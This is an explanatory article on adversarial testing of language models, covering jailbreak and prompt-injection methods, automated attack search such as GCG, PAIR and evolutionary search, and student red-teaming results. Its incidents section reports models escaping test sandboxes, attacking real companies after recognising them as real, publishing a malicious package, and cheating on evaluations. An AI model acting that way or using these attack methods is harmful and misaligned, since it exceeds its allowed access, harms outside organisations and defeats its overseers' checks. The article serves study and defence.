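# Adversarial testing of frontier language models: methods, findings and use in education

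## What adversarial testing is

Adversarial testing of a language model means attacking the model to find inputs that make it break its rules, leak information or act for the wrong party. It is more often called red teaming, a term from military exercises that usually means structured testing in which people or programs act as adversaries. Developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time) use it to look for weaknesses before real attackers do, and universities, government institutes and security companies also run exercises. The weaknesses a red team can find depend on how the model produces its answers and on the other parts of the finished product.

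### How a chatbot answers, and what holds it back

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the tokens it has so far, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, until the answer is complete. The probability of a whole text is therefore a product in which every factor depends on all that came before:

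p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The software usually picks the next token partly at random, favouring the more probable ones, so the same question can produce different answers, and an attack that fails nine times may succeed on the tenth. The model also has no separate input for instructions. The deployer's rules, a user's question and a web page the model has fetched all enter as one sequence of tokens, and the model tends to treat some of them as instructions and the rest as material only because it was trained to.

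Imagine a public library with a chatbot on its website that answers questions about opening hours, loans and the catalogue. In summer, the chatbot also helps with a treasure hunt in which children piece together a secret word, "marigold", from clues on the shelves. It needs the word to confirm correct guesses, so the staff have written it into the system prompt (the instructions a deployer gives a model before the user's first message), with an order never to reveal it.

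A model that has only learned to predict text has no built-in tendency to decline requests. Developers add one through further training. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes one way the AI company Anthropic did this. Paid workers chatted with an assistant and tried to make it behave badly. After each message, they saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one. The researchers used these choices to train a second model, the preference model, to give more harmful replies lower scores. They then used reinforcement learning to make the assistant more likely to give high-scoring replies. This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

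An assistant that refused every request would score very well on harmlessness. Anthropic therefore trained its preference model to predict helpfulness as well, but the two goals still conflict. Developers call the refusal of a legitimate request over-refusal. The library chatbot would be over-refusing if it declined to recommend a book on ciphers because the question mentioned secrets. This kind of training changes the probability of a refusal rather than setting a fixed rule, so a model is likely to refuse requests that resemble those it was trained to refuse, but less certain to refuse one in a form that nobody anticipated.

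Because of this, developers put further safeguards, or measures to stop harmful use, around the model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a September 2026 post on preparing the GPT-6 Astra model for release, lists refusals trained into the model, system-level classifiers, and offline detection and disruption of threats. A classifier is a separate model that labels an input or output as allowed or not. At the library, an input classifier could stop messages that try to extract the word, and an output filter could hold back any reply that contains it. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers check both prompts and replies. They cut the attack success rate from 86 to 4.4 per cent across 10,000 jailbreak prompts, according to a company figure reported by the Indian newspaper Business Standard in November 2026.

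Some newer classifiers read the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while producing a reply. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that simple linear probes on these numbers were about as robust as small separate classifiers, with negligible extra computation, and that combining the two improved robustness. The robustness comparison used a fixed set of jailbreaks, which is an easier test than an attacker who adapts.

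Account monitoring is slower and often happens after the fact. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, automated systems flag a conversation or an account, trained staff then assess it in context, and the company can withdraw access. A visitor who sent the library chatbot three hundred guesses in one night would stand out in the logs, even if no single message looked suspicious.

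### How the secret gets out

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something its safeguards should prevent. For example, a chatbot told to keep the word "marigold" secret might refuse to reveal it when asked directly, but agree to write an eight-line poem about a garden in which the first letters of the lines spell the secret word. An output filter that searches for the word would miss it, because the poem never writes it out. Real jailbreaks often present a restricted request as a harmless task in the same way, though some use role-play or odd spellings, and others approach the goal over several messages (a multi-turn attack). A universal jailbreak, which is much rarer and more serious, is a single reusable template that defeats safeguards on most harmful requests in a domain.

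The chatbot can also reveal the word to a visitor who isn't trying to get it. Suppose someone posts a review of a gardening book in the library's catalogue, with an extra line telling any assistant that reads the page to end its answer with the treasure-hunt word. When another visitor asks whether the book is any good, the chatbot fetches the reviews, summarises them and adds "marigold". The model has followed a prompt injection, which is an instruction that an unauthorised source has placed in text the model processes.

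Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, give a more harmful example from their work at Microsoft, in which a scammer sends an email with a hidden instruction and an assistant that summarises the victim's mail outputs a malicious link. They attribute the weakness to the difficulty language models have in telling system-level instructions from user data. Models have this difficulty because they receive both as a single sequence of tokens. Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Building Safe GenAI Applications*, also use "prompt injection" for disguised instructions that users type themselves, and call it indirect injection when the text is in a document or database.

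If the chatbot tells someone that the library closes at eight on Saturdays when it closes at five, that is an ordinary error. Nobody attacked it and no safeguard failed; the model produced a plausible but false continuation. However, a safeguard can also fail without an attack. A parent might ask what is on for children this week, and the chatbot might describe the treasure hunt and include the secret word. Bullwinkel and colleagues treat such cases as part of their work. Their team poses both as attackers and as harmless users who stumble into a failure, and their scheme for describing an attack covers both.

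### Benchmarks, capability evaluations and quality tests

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a fixed way of scoring them. The library could write a hundred questions that ask for the word, put them to every chatbot on the market and compare the percentages. A human red team instead adapts its questions to the answers it gets, which gives it much of its strength. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that benchmarks measure kinds of harm that people have already defined, while a red team can look for new ones. In one operation, they connected a persuasive model to speech software to see whether the combination could carry out a spoken scam from beginning to end.

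In practice, red teaming and safety benchmarking overlap. Scale AI's *Fortress*, for example, is a benchmark of more than 1,000 adversarial prompts that experts wrote to test safeguards, each with a harmless counterpart that measures over-refusal. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) notes that semi-automated and fully automated red teaming methods also blur the distinction.

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, regardless of what its safeguards allow. It could test whether the library chatbot can write an acrostic, while a red team would test whether the chatbot will write one that gives away the word. A chatbot that cannot write acrostics cannot leak the word through one. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe the same dependence on capability with base64, an encoding that turns data into strings of letters, digits and a few symbols. A large model may understand and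 follow malicious instructions in base64, but a small model may not understand the encoding at all, and testing it that way would probably waste the team's time.

Ordinary quality testing checks whether the product does its job for its intended users. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) pairs red teaming, which identifies failures, with field testing, which determines how often they occur in regular use. The library would need both, because its red team can establish that the poem works but not how many visitors would think of asking for one.

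### From war games to DEF CON

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the colours in "red team" and "blue team" to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. In Cold War simulations at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, red stood for the Soviet Union. The US National Security Agency brought red teams to computer security in the 1980s to test classified systems. In the 1990s, organisations hired "tiger teams" of specialists to attack their defences.

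People were attacking chatbots well before the military term "red teaming" became common in AI. In 2016 Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay after hostile users provoked it into sending racist tweets, and by 2021 researchers had published about 5,000 conversations in which crowd workers tried to draw offensive remarks from dialogue systems. Two studies in 2022 strongly influenced later work. The first, *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022), came from the AI company DeepMind and used a model rather than people to write the test questions. A chatbot built on a model with 280 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) answered them, and a classifier picked out the offensive replies. Of half a million questions, 18,444 (3.7 per cent) drew an offensive reply.

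When Perez and colleagues trained the questioning model to provoke more offensive replies, the rate passed 40 per cent in one setting, but the model relied heavily on one kind of question, and 78 per cent of its questions contained the word "invisible". The researchers also cautioned that if no question elicits harm, that is evidence of low risk only for the kind of questions in the test.

Ganguli and colleagues had 324 crowd workers in the United States attack models of up to 52 billion parameters, and released all 38,961 attacks. Models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback became harder to attack as they grew larger, but the other types showed no such trend. Roughly 50 of the workers produced about 80 per cent of the attacks. The researchers also left "harmful" undefined and relied on the workers' judgement, so the data reflect what a rather small group of people found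 objectionable and thought of trying.

ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and in August 2023 adversarial testing reached the public at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* gives the organisers' count of 2,244 people testing eight models in more than 17,000 conversations over two and a half days. *Red Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (Mislove, 2023), an account from the White House science office, mentions participants from 16 community colleges, an early use of adversarial testing in education. Michigan Public's *What happens when thousands of hackers try to break AI chatbots* (2023) describes a task similar to the library's problem, in which a participant, Ben Bowman, tricked a chatbot into revealing a credit card number it was supposed to keep secret.

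Since then, many models have begun to work as agents, which use tools such as a browser or a code editor to carry out tasks in several steps. If the library chatbot could also send email and open borrowers' records, an attacker could use the line in the book review to get borrowers' addresses, which would do more harm than spoiling a children's treasure hunt.

Programs now also do much of the attacking. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 publicly documented cases of red teaming, of which 190 were works on automated approaches and 38 were instances of manual testing. These figures cover only published work, and companies keep many of their exercises private, so the true proportion may differ. But the lean toward automation is consistent with the experience of Microsoft, which had too many products to test entirely by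 hand.

### Competing definitions

The term still has no agreed scope. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI called red teaming "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) describes this as strikingly vague, and the rest of the order's definition does little to narrow it. The definition includes "limitations" and undesirable behaviour among the things to look for, and treats adversarial methods as usual but not required, so even a minor factual error, such as a wrong library closing time, might count as a finding.

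Developers differ over whether red teaming includes fixing the problems it finds. Ganguli and colleagues define it as probing a model for harmful outputs and then updating the model to avoid them. Microsoft's red team only identifies risks and leaves mitigation to product teams. Bullwinkel and colleagues see the core of the work as emulating real attacks on end-to-end systems, including the filters, databases and other software around a model.

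Majumdar and colleagues argue for a much broader kind of red teaming, an exercise in critical thinking that should accompany a project from the first idea to its retirement. They object that AI companies mostly test what they have already built. A broader red team would ask why the library's chatbot has to hold the secret word at all, when a simple web form could check the children's guesses. That change would defeat both the poem and the planted review, but a team told to attack the finished chatbot might never suggest it.

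*AI Security Priorities* (2026) uses "red teaming" to mean attacks on AI laboratories themselves by teams that imitate adversaries ranging from persistent non-state groups to well-funded nation states. *Comparison requires valid measurement* calls the current use of the term overly broad and limits its detailed argument to jailbreaking.

Because of this disagreement, a developer's bare statement that it has red-teamed a model does not establish what the testers attacked, which safeguards were switched on, or what would have counted as a failure. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues examined six exercises in 2024 and found that the goals, the testers and the amount of disclosure all varied. They concluded that offering red teaming as a cure for every risk "verges on security theater". The 2026 review found that two exercises that nominally test the same system for the same class of harm can have almost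 no instructions in common.

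## How a human red-teaming exercise is planned and run

Many attempts in a red-teaming exercise fail. A failed attempt may mean that the safeguards work, or only that the testers lacked the skill, time or access to defeat them. Which is more likely depends largely on choices the organisers make before testing begins.

### The threat model and the prohibited outcomes

Planning starts with a threat model, a statement of who the attacker is, what they want, and what access, skill and budget they have. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, suggest beginning each area of testing with the question "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" For the library chatbot, the attacker might be a ten-year-old with a phone and a free afternoon who wants to win the treasure hunt, or a vandal who hides instructions in book reviews.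 The child needs the chat window, but the vandal never uses it, so an exercise in which testers only chat gives no evidence about the vandal.

At OpenAI, internal staff usually set the first priorities, because they have seen early evaluation results and know which new abilities to expect. Outside experts then refine them. The priorities for GPT-4 included the natural sciences, cybersecurity and power-seeking behaviour, and those for the image generator DALL-E 3 included misinformation and biased pictures. The think tank IAPS (2024), which advised the US standards agency NIST, also wanted red teams to simulate attackers who are well resourced, persistent and highly motivated. A short exercise that simulates only a casual user cannot rule out the problems such an attacker would find.

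The organisers also need a list of prohibited outcomes. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, guidance from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), advises developers to derive the list from their own policies. For example, a rule against using the model for cyberattacks becomes a requirement that the safeguards prevent such use. At the library, the rule "never reveal the word" does not specify whether hints count. If the chatbot confirms that the word has eight letters and names an orange flower, one tester may record a failure and another a pass.

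A list can also be too narrow. Testers of GPT-4o found that the model sometimes answered in an imitation of the user's voice. A tester who checked only for banned topics could easily have dismissed this as a glitch, but OpenAI used the testers' data to develop new safeguards and evaluations. According to Ahmad and colleagues, OpenAI often gives testers open-ended instructions when it is looking for new risks. More structured exercises may fix the topics, the threat models and the format of the findings in advance.

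### Choosing the testers

Ganguli and colleagues had crowd workers attack Anthropic's early models, which had learned partly from Python code. Nobody tried to get harmful code out of the models, so the lack of such code in the results probably had more to do with the testers than with the models. The researchers thought that domain experts might have tried, and that the instructions could have mentioned the possibility, but they had kept the instructions loose to encourage creativity. Someone who saw only that the models had produced no harmful code might have concluded that they were safe in this respect.

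A company's internal team can start earliest, and it can work on products that outsiders can't access because of trade secrets or legal limits. However, its members may not know enough about the people who will use the product. According to Majumdar and colleagues, most employees who do this work have limited proficiency in linguistic, cultural, historical, legal or ethical matters. Employees are also testing their own employer's product, and Ahmad and colleagues say that one benefit of bringing in outsiders is fewer real or perceived conflicts of interest.

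Contracted domain experts can recognise failures that other testers would miss. OpenAI had scientists assess how well its o1 models could develop protocols for biological experiments, and someone without laboratory training could hardly judge whether such a protocol would work. Ahmad and colleagues expect this problem to grow, because testers need to know more to judge the answers of more capable models. But a good biologist may not know how to attack a model, so CDT (2024), an American digital rights group, wanted developers to teach red teams the common ways around safeguards. Without that training, a biologist may find nothing harmful only because the model refused a direct question.

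Government institutes can get access that the public does not have. UK AISI has tested the safeguards of a range of frontier systems before and after release, and in July 2026 it reported on its red teaming of the monitoring systems that frontier companies use internally. Anthropic credits UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, with materially improving the security of its systems. UK AISI's work with Anthropic and OpenAI is voluntary and depends on the developers' consent.

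Open competitions bring in many more people and ideas. Organisers can also repeat them in rounds, as Schwartz and colleagues suggest, to check whether an update has created new vulnerabilities or weakened an old fix. But contestants pursue whatever scores points. In HackAPrompt, a global competition, the objective was almost always to make a model print one fixed sentence. *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023) asks whether this influenced the contestants' strategies. A contest that awarded a prize for making the library's chatbot say "marigold" would give the library little evidence on whether the chatbot reveals borrowers' names.

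### Access, budget and stopping

Testers may work on an early version of the model without safeguards, a version that has learned to refuse some requests, a nearly finished system with filters, or the public product. An early version helps the developer learn what the model can do. Ahmad and colleagues warn that it is often harder to use and less helpful than the finished one, so it may fail to produce something dangerous because its training is incomplete rather than because it lacks the ability. The public product gives the most realistic results, because it includes account monitoring and enforcement, but by then any user can find the same flaws.

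When an attack on the complete product fails, testers cannot tell which layer stopped it. Suppose the library's input filter blocks every message that contains "secret". The testers don't learn whether the model would have revealed the secret word, and a visitor who avoids the term "secret" reaches a model that nobody has tested. UK AISI recommends testing the components separately and combining the results to estimate how much the safeguards slow down an attacker.

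The number of attempts matters because a model's replies to the same prompt vary. One person interviewed by Inie and colleagues described testers who regenerate a reply a hundred times and get a toxic answer in twelve cases. At that rate, a tester who tried the prompt once would have an 88 per cent chance of missing the failure, and one who tried it five times would still have a 53 per cent chance (0.88⁵).

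The same reasoning gives a rough limit on what a null result can establish. If each attempt has a probability p of succeeding, the probability that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives:

p ≈ 3/n

If three hundred attempts in a row fail, the true success rate could therefore still be as high as 1 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. If the public makes 50,000 similar attempts in a year, as many as 500 could succeed. The limit applies only to similar attempts, so three hundred polite requests for the word do not show how often acrostics would succeed.

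To make such calculations, the team has to record failed attempts as well as successful ones. OpenAI commonly asks testers for the prompt and reply (or the whole conversation), the category of the finding, and a risk rating with the reasoning behind it. Its staff can then use good prompts as the starting point for automated tests of later models. Most people in the interview study kept no structured records, although many thought they should, and one called his notes "a jumbled mess".

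Most of the non-professionals spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on an attack. They had no clear stopping rule and stopped when the output was "good enough". That makes sense for someone who wants one striking example, but a developer who stops at the first success does not learn how many other weaknesses there are. Stopping when the money runs out shows only that the team found nothing more within that budget. UK AISI also wants developers to plan regular reassessments, because new jailbreaks can defeat safeguards that were good enough at release.

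### How people search for a way in

Inie and colleagues interviewed 28 people in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT appeared. They approached the most active people in online discussions of jailbreaking and asked each one to suggest others. The participants included professors, software engineers, a penetration tester, an artist and someone who handled the inventory at a cannabis farm. The researchers derived 12 strategies from almost 27 hours of recordings. They arranged the strategies in five groups and divided them into 35 techniques.

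The language strategies change how the tester words the request. Testers write it in code or an encoding, imitate instructions from the deployer (which the study calls prompt injection), or adjust the style, for example by being very formal. The rhetorical strategies are persuasion and a kind of naive questioning that brings out a model's biases. Testers also create possible worlds by having the model emulate a computer or by inventing a setting where other rules apply. They turn a request into fiction by switching genre, redirecting a story already under way or assigning roles. The last group, stratagems, relies on some knowledge of how models work. Testers regenerate replies or start new conversations until the attack works, or they ask the model to help with it.

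A tester at the library might combine several of these. She could chat about summer flowers, ask the chatbot to play a gardener, and then ask the gardener for the first letter of a certain plant, then the second, and so on. The new setting makes the request look harmless, and splitting it up keeps the whole word out of any single reply. The conversation also escalates, with each message asking for slightly more than the last. One interviewee described escalating in this way, starting with a question the model would readily answer and asking for more each time.

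Most participants improvised, but one described a grid with types of attack along one side and attributes such as ethnicity, gender and age along the other. An empty cell means nobody tried that combination, which a list of successful attacks would not show. Another participant wrote the system prompt himself, including the answer the model had to withhold, so he could check whether an attack had really worked.

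The interviews cannot show how often these strategies succeed, and they cover only people who shared their attacks openly and described their intentions as harmless. The researchers expected specific techniques to go out of date sooner than the broader strategies.

Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues describe a structured challenge at Sapienza University of Rome in *Guarding the Guardrails*. Forty-eight master's students each had two hours to attack Minerva-7B, a small model trained on Italian and English text. They worked in groups, mostly in Italian, on nine tasks that ranged from eliciting gender bias to getting the model to reveal a hidden word. They produced 1,364 conversations with about three attacking messages each, and 185 of these conversations (13.6 per cent) succeeded.

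The researchers then labelled the techniques in each conversation and sorted them into seven families. They counted direct requests and ready-made automatic attacks separately. Many conversations contain several techniques, so they appear in more than one row.

| Family | What the tester does | Conversations | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Escalates gradually, plants false premises or gives many examples of compliance | 198 | 34 | 17.2% |
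| Impersonation and fiction | Assigns a role or places the request in a story, game or research project | 696 | 105 | 15.1% |
| Persuasion | Appeals to logic, authority, emotion or urgency | 250 | 36 | 14.4% |
| Cognitive overload | Buries the request among other tasks or splits it into parts | 289 | 38 | 13.1% |
| Goal conflict | Gives instructions that compete with the safeguards | 624 | 74 | 11.9% |
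| Privilege escalation | Claims special rights, such as an administrator's | 100 | 11 | 11.0% |
| Encoding and obfuscation | Misspells, encodes or rewrites the request | 139 | 13 | 9.4% |
| Automatic attacks | Reuses trigger text that a program found earlier | 51 | 12 | 23.5% |
| No technique | Asks directly | 110 | 7 | 6.4% |

"Data poisoning" usually means corrupting a model's training data, but here it refers to the content of the conversation.

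Direct requests had the lowest success rate, so the techniques seem to help. The ranking of the technique families is much less certain, because the students chose their own techniques and the tasks differed greatly in difficulty. For example, 48 per cent of attacks succeeded on the task of getting the model to break an arbitrary rule in its system prompt, so any technique that students often used on that task would look strong. The low rate for encoding may partly reflect Minerva's small size, and a larger model that can read encoded text might be more vulnerable. The rates also do not carry over to frontier models, which are far larger and usually have filters around them.

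### When agents leave the test environment

Developers who want to measure an agent's hacking skills must give it working tools and something to attack. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Anthropic then checked 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, which made up three incidents, a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems.

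The models were doing capture-the-flag challenges, in which the attacker must break into another machine on a network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Their instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but it had a live connection because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, an outside company that provided the environment.

In one incident, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. When Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the fictional company, it attacked the real one and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of its data. In all four runs of this test, the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, but continued the attack. In another incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. The package stayed there for about an hour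 and ran on 15 real systems. An unreleased research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped after concluding that the target was real. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact had noticed anything.

Anthropic named several precautions that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely, including checking every route to the internet before the tests, watching the logs in real time and telling the models which systems were out of bounds. The models also ran without the usual classifiers and monitoring, because the purpose was to measure what they could do. Switching safeguards off shows a model's abilities more clearly, but safety then depends much more on the test environment.

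A test at UK AISI went wrong in a different way. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* reports that the institute found no escape from the test environment and no resulting harm. Since the access was intentional, better isolation was not the missing precaution.

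In July, Anthropic described its three incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend). By the end of August, it blamed operational security and also two alignment problems, "motivated reasoning" and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. In a later assessment, Anthropic acknowledged that its audits before release had not warned it of misalignment this severe. The audits probably missed it because they did not put the models in a similar situation. Anthropic has since added such a test, a deliberately misconfigured capture-the-flag task with no solution inside the permitted area.

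Anthropic also stopped external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models for several weeks and internal ones more briefly. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company paused some higher-risk training too. When testing resumed, Anthropic introduced real-time detection. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that Anthropic also set new rules for outside testers and temporarily moved 150 engineers to work mainly on security. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks (Nolan, 2026). At the end of August, Anthropic was still planning an independent review with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

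A contained test can also produce a misleading score. In July 2026, UK AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so a model that passes such a test may not have solved the problem as intended.

### Products, users and languages

The containment failures support an earlier criticism by Majumdar and colleagues that red teams concentrate on flaws in the model and neglect the system around it, including the people and organisations that run it. A test of Claude alone, for example, would not have uncovered the misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. Majumdar and colleagues also complain that most testing is only in English.

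Developers can make a red-teaming exercise more realistic by bringing the test conditions closer to actual use. Bullwinkel and colleagues test complete products, and OpenAI gives some testers the interface that customers will use. CDT also wanted red teams to work in realistic deployment environments. Before a launch, developers can only partly reproduce these conditions, because account enforcement and other parts of the finished service may not be in place yet.

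Adding more attacks would do little for ordinary users who are not adversaries, such as someone in distress who confides in a chatbot. Whether the reply harms such a user depends a great deal on the individual. Bullwinkel and colleagues have examined how a chatbot responds to users in distress, and are working with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine to write guidelines for this kind of testing. Ahmad and colleagues accept that developers also need to do more to find out how the public wants models to behave.

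The evidence is mixed on whether a model's safety behaviour in English carries over to other languages. Microsoft did all the post-training of its Phi-3.5 models, including safety training, in English. Bullwinkel and colleagues nevertheless found that refusals and resistance to jailbreaks carried over "surprisingly well" to Chinese, Spanish and Dutch, which all have plenty of text for a model to learn from. Giarrusso and colleagues cite research in which safety filters were significantly less effective in languages with much less text. If red-teamers find no failures in English, that may therefore be reasonable evidence about how the model behaves in Spanish, but it is much weaker evidence about Yoruba.

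### The burden on testers

Red teamers may spend their days reading hateful or violent text and trying to make the model produce more of it. Ahmad and colleagues warn that this can reduce productivity and cause psychological harm, and they are especially concerned about testers from marginalised groups. They recommend mental health support, fair pay and informed consent, but give no figures on how many testers are harmed or how well these measures work.

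A test can also become personal. One participant in the study by Inie and colleagues was testing a model as a counsellor and told it about his own, fairly ordinary problems. The model suggested that he kill himself. Most participants attacked models in their own time, out of curiosity or for fun, and could stop whenever they liked, which may be harder for someone who does the work for a living.

Ahmad and colleagues expect automated attacks to reduce the time that testers spend reviewing unpleasant material. But a tester's discomfort is part of how these harms are measured, and Bullwinkel and colleagues include "do these outputs make me feel uncomfortable?" among the questions that only a person can answer.

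## How attacks are generated automatically

A human tester thinks of an attack, reads the reply and decides what to try next. A program can repeat these steps thousands of times, but someone first has to turn the aim of the test into a score for the program to raise.

### The search problem

The program searches the inputs an attacker could send for the one that earns the highest average score from a judge (the person or model that decides whether a response counts as a failure). In symbols:

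maximise over x ∈ X: E[ J(g, y) ], with y ~ M(x) and at most B queries

The goal g might be to get the word "marigold" out of the library chatbot. X is the set of inputs x that the threat model allows. For the child with the phone, it contains anything that fits in the chat window, and for the vandal, anything that fits in a book review. M is the system under attack, and y ~ M(x) means y is one random draw from the replies M could give to x. J(g, y) is the judge's score for that reply, from 0 if the attack achieved nothing to 1 if it reached the goal. E is the average over all possible replies. If the judge gives only 0 or 1, this average is the probability that the attack works. The budget B is the number of times the program may query the system.

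The program can estimate the average only by sending the same input several times, so it can try fewer inputs. With a limit of 800 queries and ten queries per input, it can try 80.

For a universal jailbreak, the program looks for a template t that works for many goals:

maximise over t ∈ T: (1/|G|) · Σ E[ J(g, y) ], summed over all g ∈ G, with y ~ M(t(g))

T is the set of allowed templates, G is the set of goals, |G| is the number of goals, and t(g) is template t with goal g filled in. Suppose the treasure hunt has twenty secret words instead of one. A trick that relies on the marigold being orange might always work for that word and never for the other nineteen, which would give an average success rate of 0.05. A poem template that always works for eighteen of the words and never for the other two averages 0.9.

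*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes most such attacks as a loop of four steps: propose, score, select and update. Suppose the library lets a program send 30 messages to its chatbot. The program proposes three: a direct question, a claim to be a librarian and a request for a riddle. The chatbot refuses the first two, which score 0, but its riddle mentions an orange flower, and the judge gives it 0.4. The program selects the riddle request and updates its records with the messages, replies and scores. In the next round, it proposes three variations on that request. One asks for a separate riddle for each letter, and the reply gives away the whole word and scores 1. The program then sends this message ten more times and gets the word seven times, so it reports a success rate of about 70 per cent after 16 queries.

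The program returns the best attack it found, which isn't necessarily the best there is. So although a high score proves that there is a weakness, a low score may only mean that the search was poor.

### Four families of attack

Gradient attacks search for tokens using gradients, which measure how a small change to the input would change the output. Computing gradients requires the model's weights (its parameters), so outsiders can do this only for models with public weights. The best-known method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), dates from 2023. It starts with a request, a row of filler tokens and the opening of the reply that the attacker wants, such as "The secret word is". It uses gradients to pick swaps of filler tokens that are likely to make that opening more probable, tests a batch of them, keeps the best and repeats. This turns the filler into a suffix, usually gibberish, that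 makes the model more likely to comply. GCG takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to optimise a 20-token suffix.

Nasr and colleagues used gradients to attack one defence and succeeded 96 per cent of the time, but they call current gradient attacks "still unreliable" because small changes in wording can have large and unpredictable effects. According to Purpura and colleagues, developers commonly block adversarial suffixes with filters that detect improbable text. Some suffixes found on open models have also worked on closed ones, but not reliably.

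Another approach is to have a second language model write the attacks. PAIR, also from 2023, gives this attacker model a goal and lets it message the target. After each refusal, the attacker model receives the target's reply and a judge's score, then rewrites its prompt. Its weights stay the same, and only its record of past attempts changes. The resulting prompts are readable, and the method needs only ordinary access to the chatbot. A related method, TAP, explores several lines of attack in a tree. The target usually receives each version as a new request, so these are not multi-turn attacks in the usual sense. Crescendo (2024) automates multi-turn attacks, building on the target's earlier answers.

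In 2025, Nasr and colleagues found that expert humans still routinely outperformed existing automated attacks. Attacks in which a model rewrites the prompt have become more effective as the attacker models have improved. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, found that with the same number of queries, an attacker model that could revise its prompt after each reply succeeded more often than one that made independent attempts. The difference was larger when there were many queries.

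Evolutionary search starts with a pool of attacks instead of a single one. The program changes or combines some of them, scores the results and keeps the best for the next round, ending with a collection of attacks. Early programs swapped words for synonyms, but newer ones have a language model write the variations. A program can also work through combinations of known techniques. The seven families of techniques that the students in Rome used make 21 pairs, and a program can try them all, including those a person would dismiss as silly.

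In the version by Nasr and colleagues, the program sorts attacks by length and diversity and keeps the best one in each category, so that no single style dominates. A critic model scores each attempt from 1 to 10, because a pass or fail score would not distinguish near misses from hopeless attempts, and the search would be little better than random.

Researchers tested an evolutionary search on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle tasks such as travel bookings while reading text that contains planted instructions. The benchmark's fixed attack never worked against GPT-5 Mini, but the evolutionary search succeeded in 75 per cent of cases, with a median of 58 queries in the successful ones. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the success rate rose from 30 per cent with the fixed attack to 100 per cent with the search, which took a median of 13 queries. Both models date from 2025, so the rates are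 little evidence about current models, but they show that testing with a fixed list of attacks can greatly understate a model's vulnerability.

Reinforcement learning changes the attacker model itself. Its input is a set of goals and a judge, and its output is a trained attacker that can write prompts for new goals. If θ stands for the attacker's weights and π_θ(g) for the attacks it writes for goal g, the task becomes:

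maximise over θ: E[ J(g, y) ], with x ~ π_θ(g) and y ~ M(x)

Perez and colleagues trained an attacker model in 2022 to provoke offensive replies. Nasr and colleagues gave their attacker five tries per session and ran 32 sessions for each sample. The training algorithm then made the attacker more likely to produce the kind of writing that had scored well. Against one defence, the attacker at first got only refusals, then found a few prompts that partly worked and quickly refined them. Training an attacker takes more resources than searching for a single prompt, but the trained attacker keeps what it has learned.

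Nasr and colleagues defeated 12 published defences using gradients, evolutionary search, reinforcement learning and a human competition. Attack success rates were above 90 per cent for most of the defences, though most of the original papers had reported rates near zero.

### GPT-Red

*Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how OpenAI used reinforcement learning to red team its browser agent. In July 2026, the company introduced GPT-Red, a much more general attacker also trained with reinforcement learning. Its training started from GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's best model, and used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for a recent GPT-5 model. Wallace and colleagues call it the largest safety training run on record.

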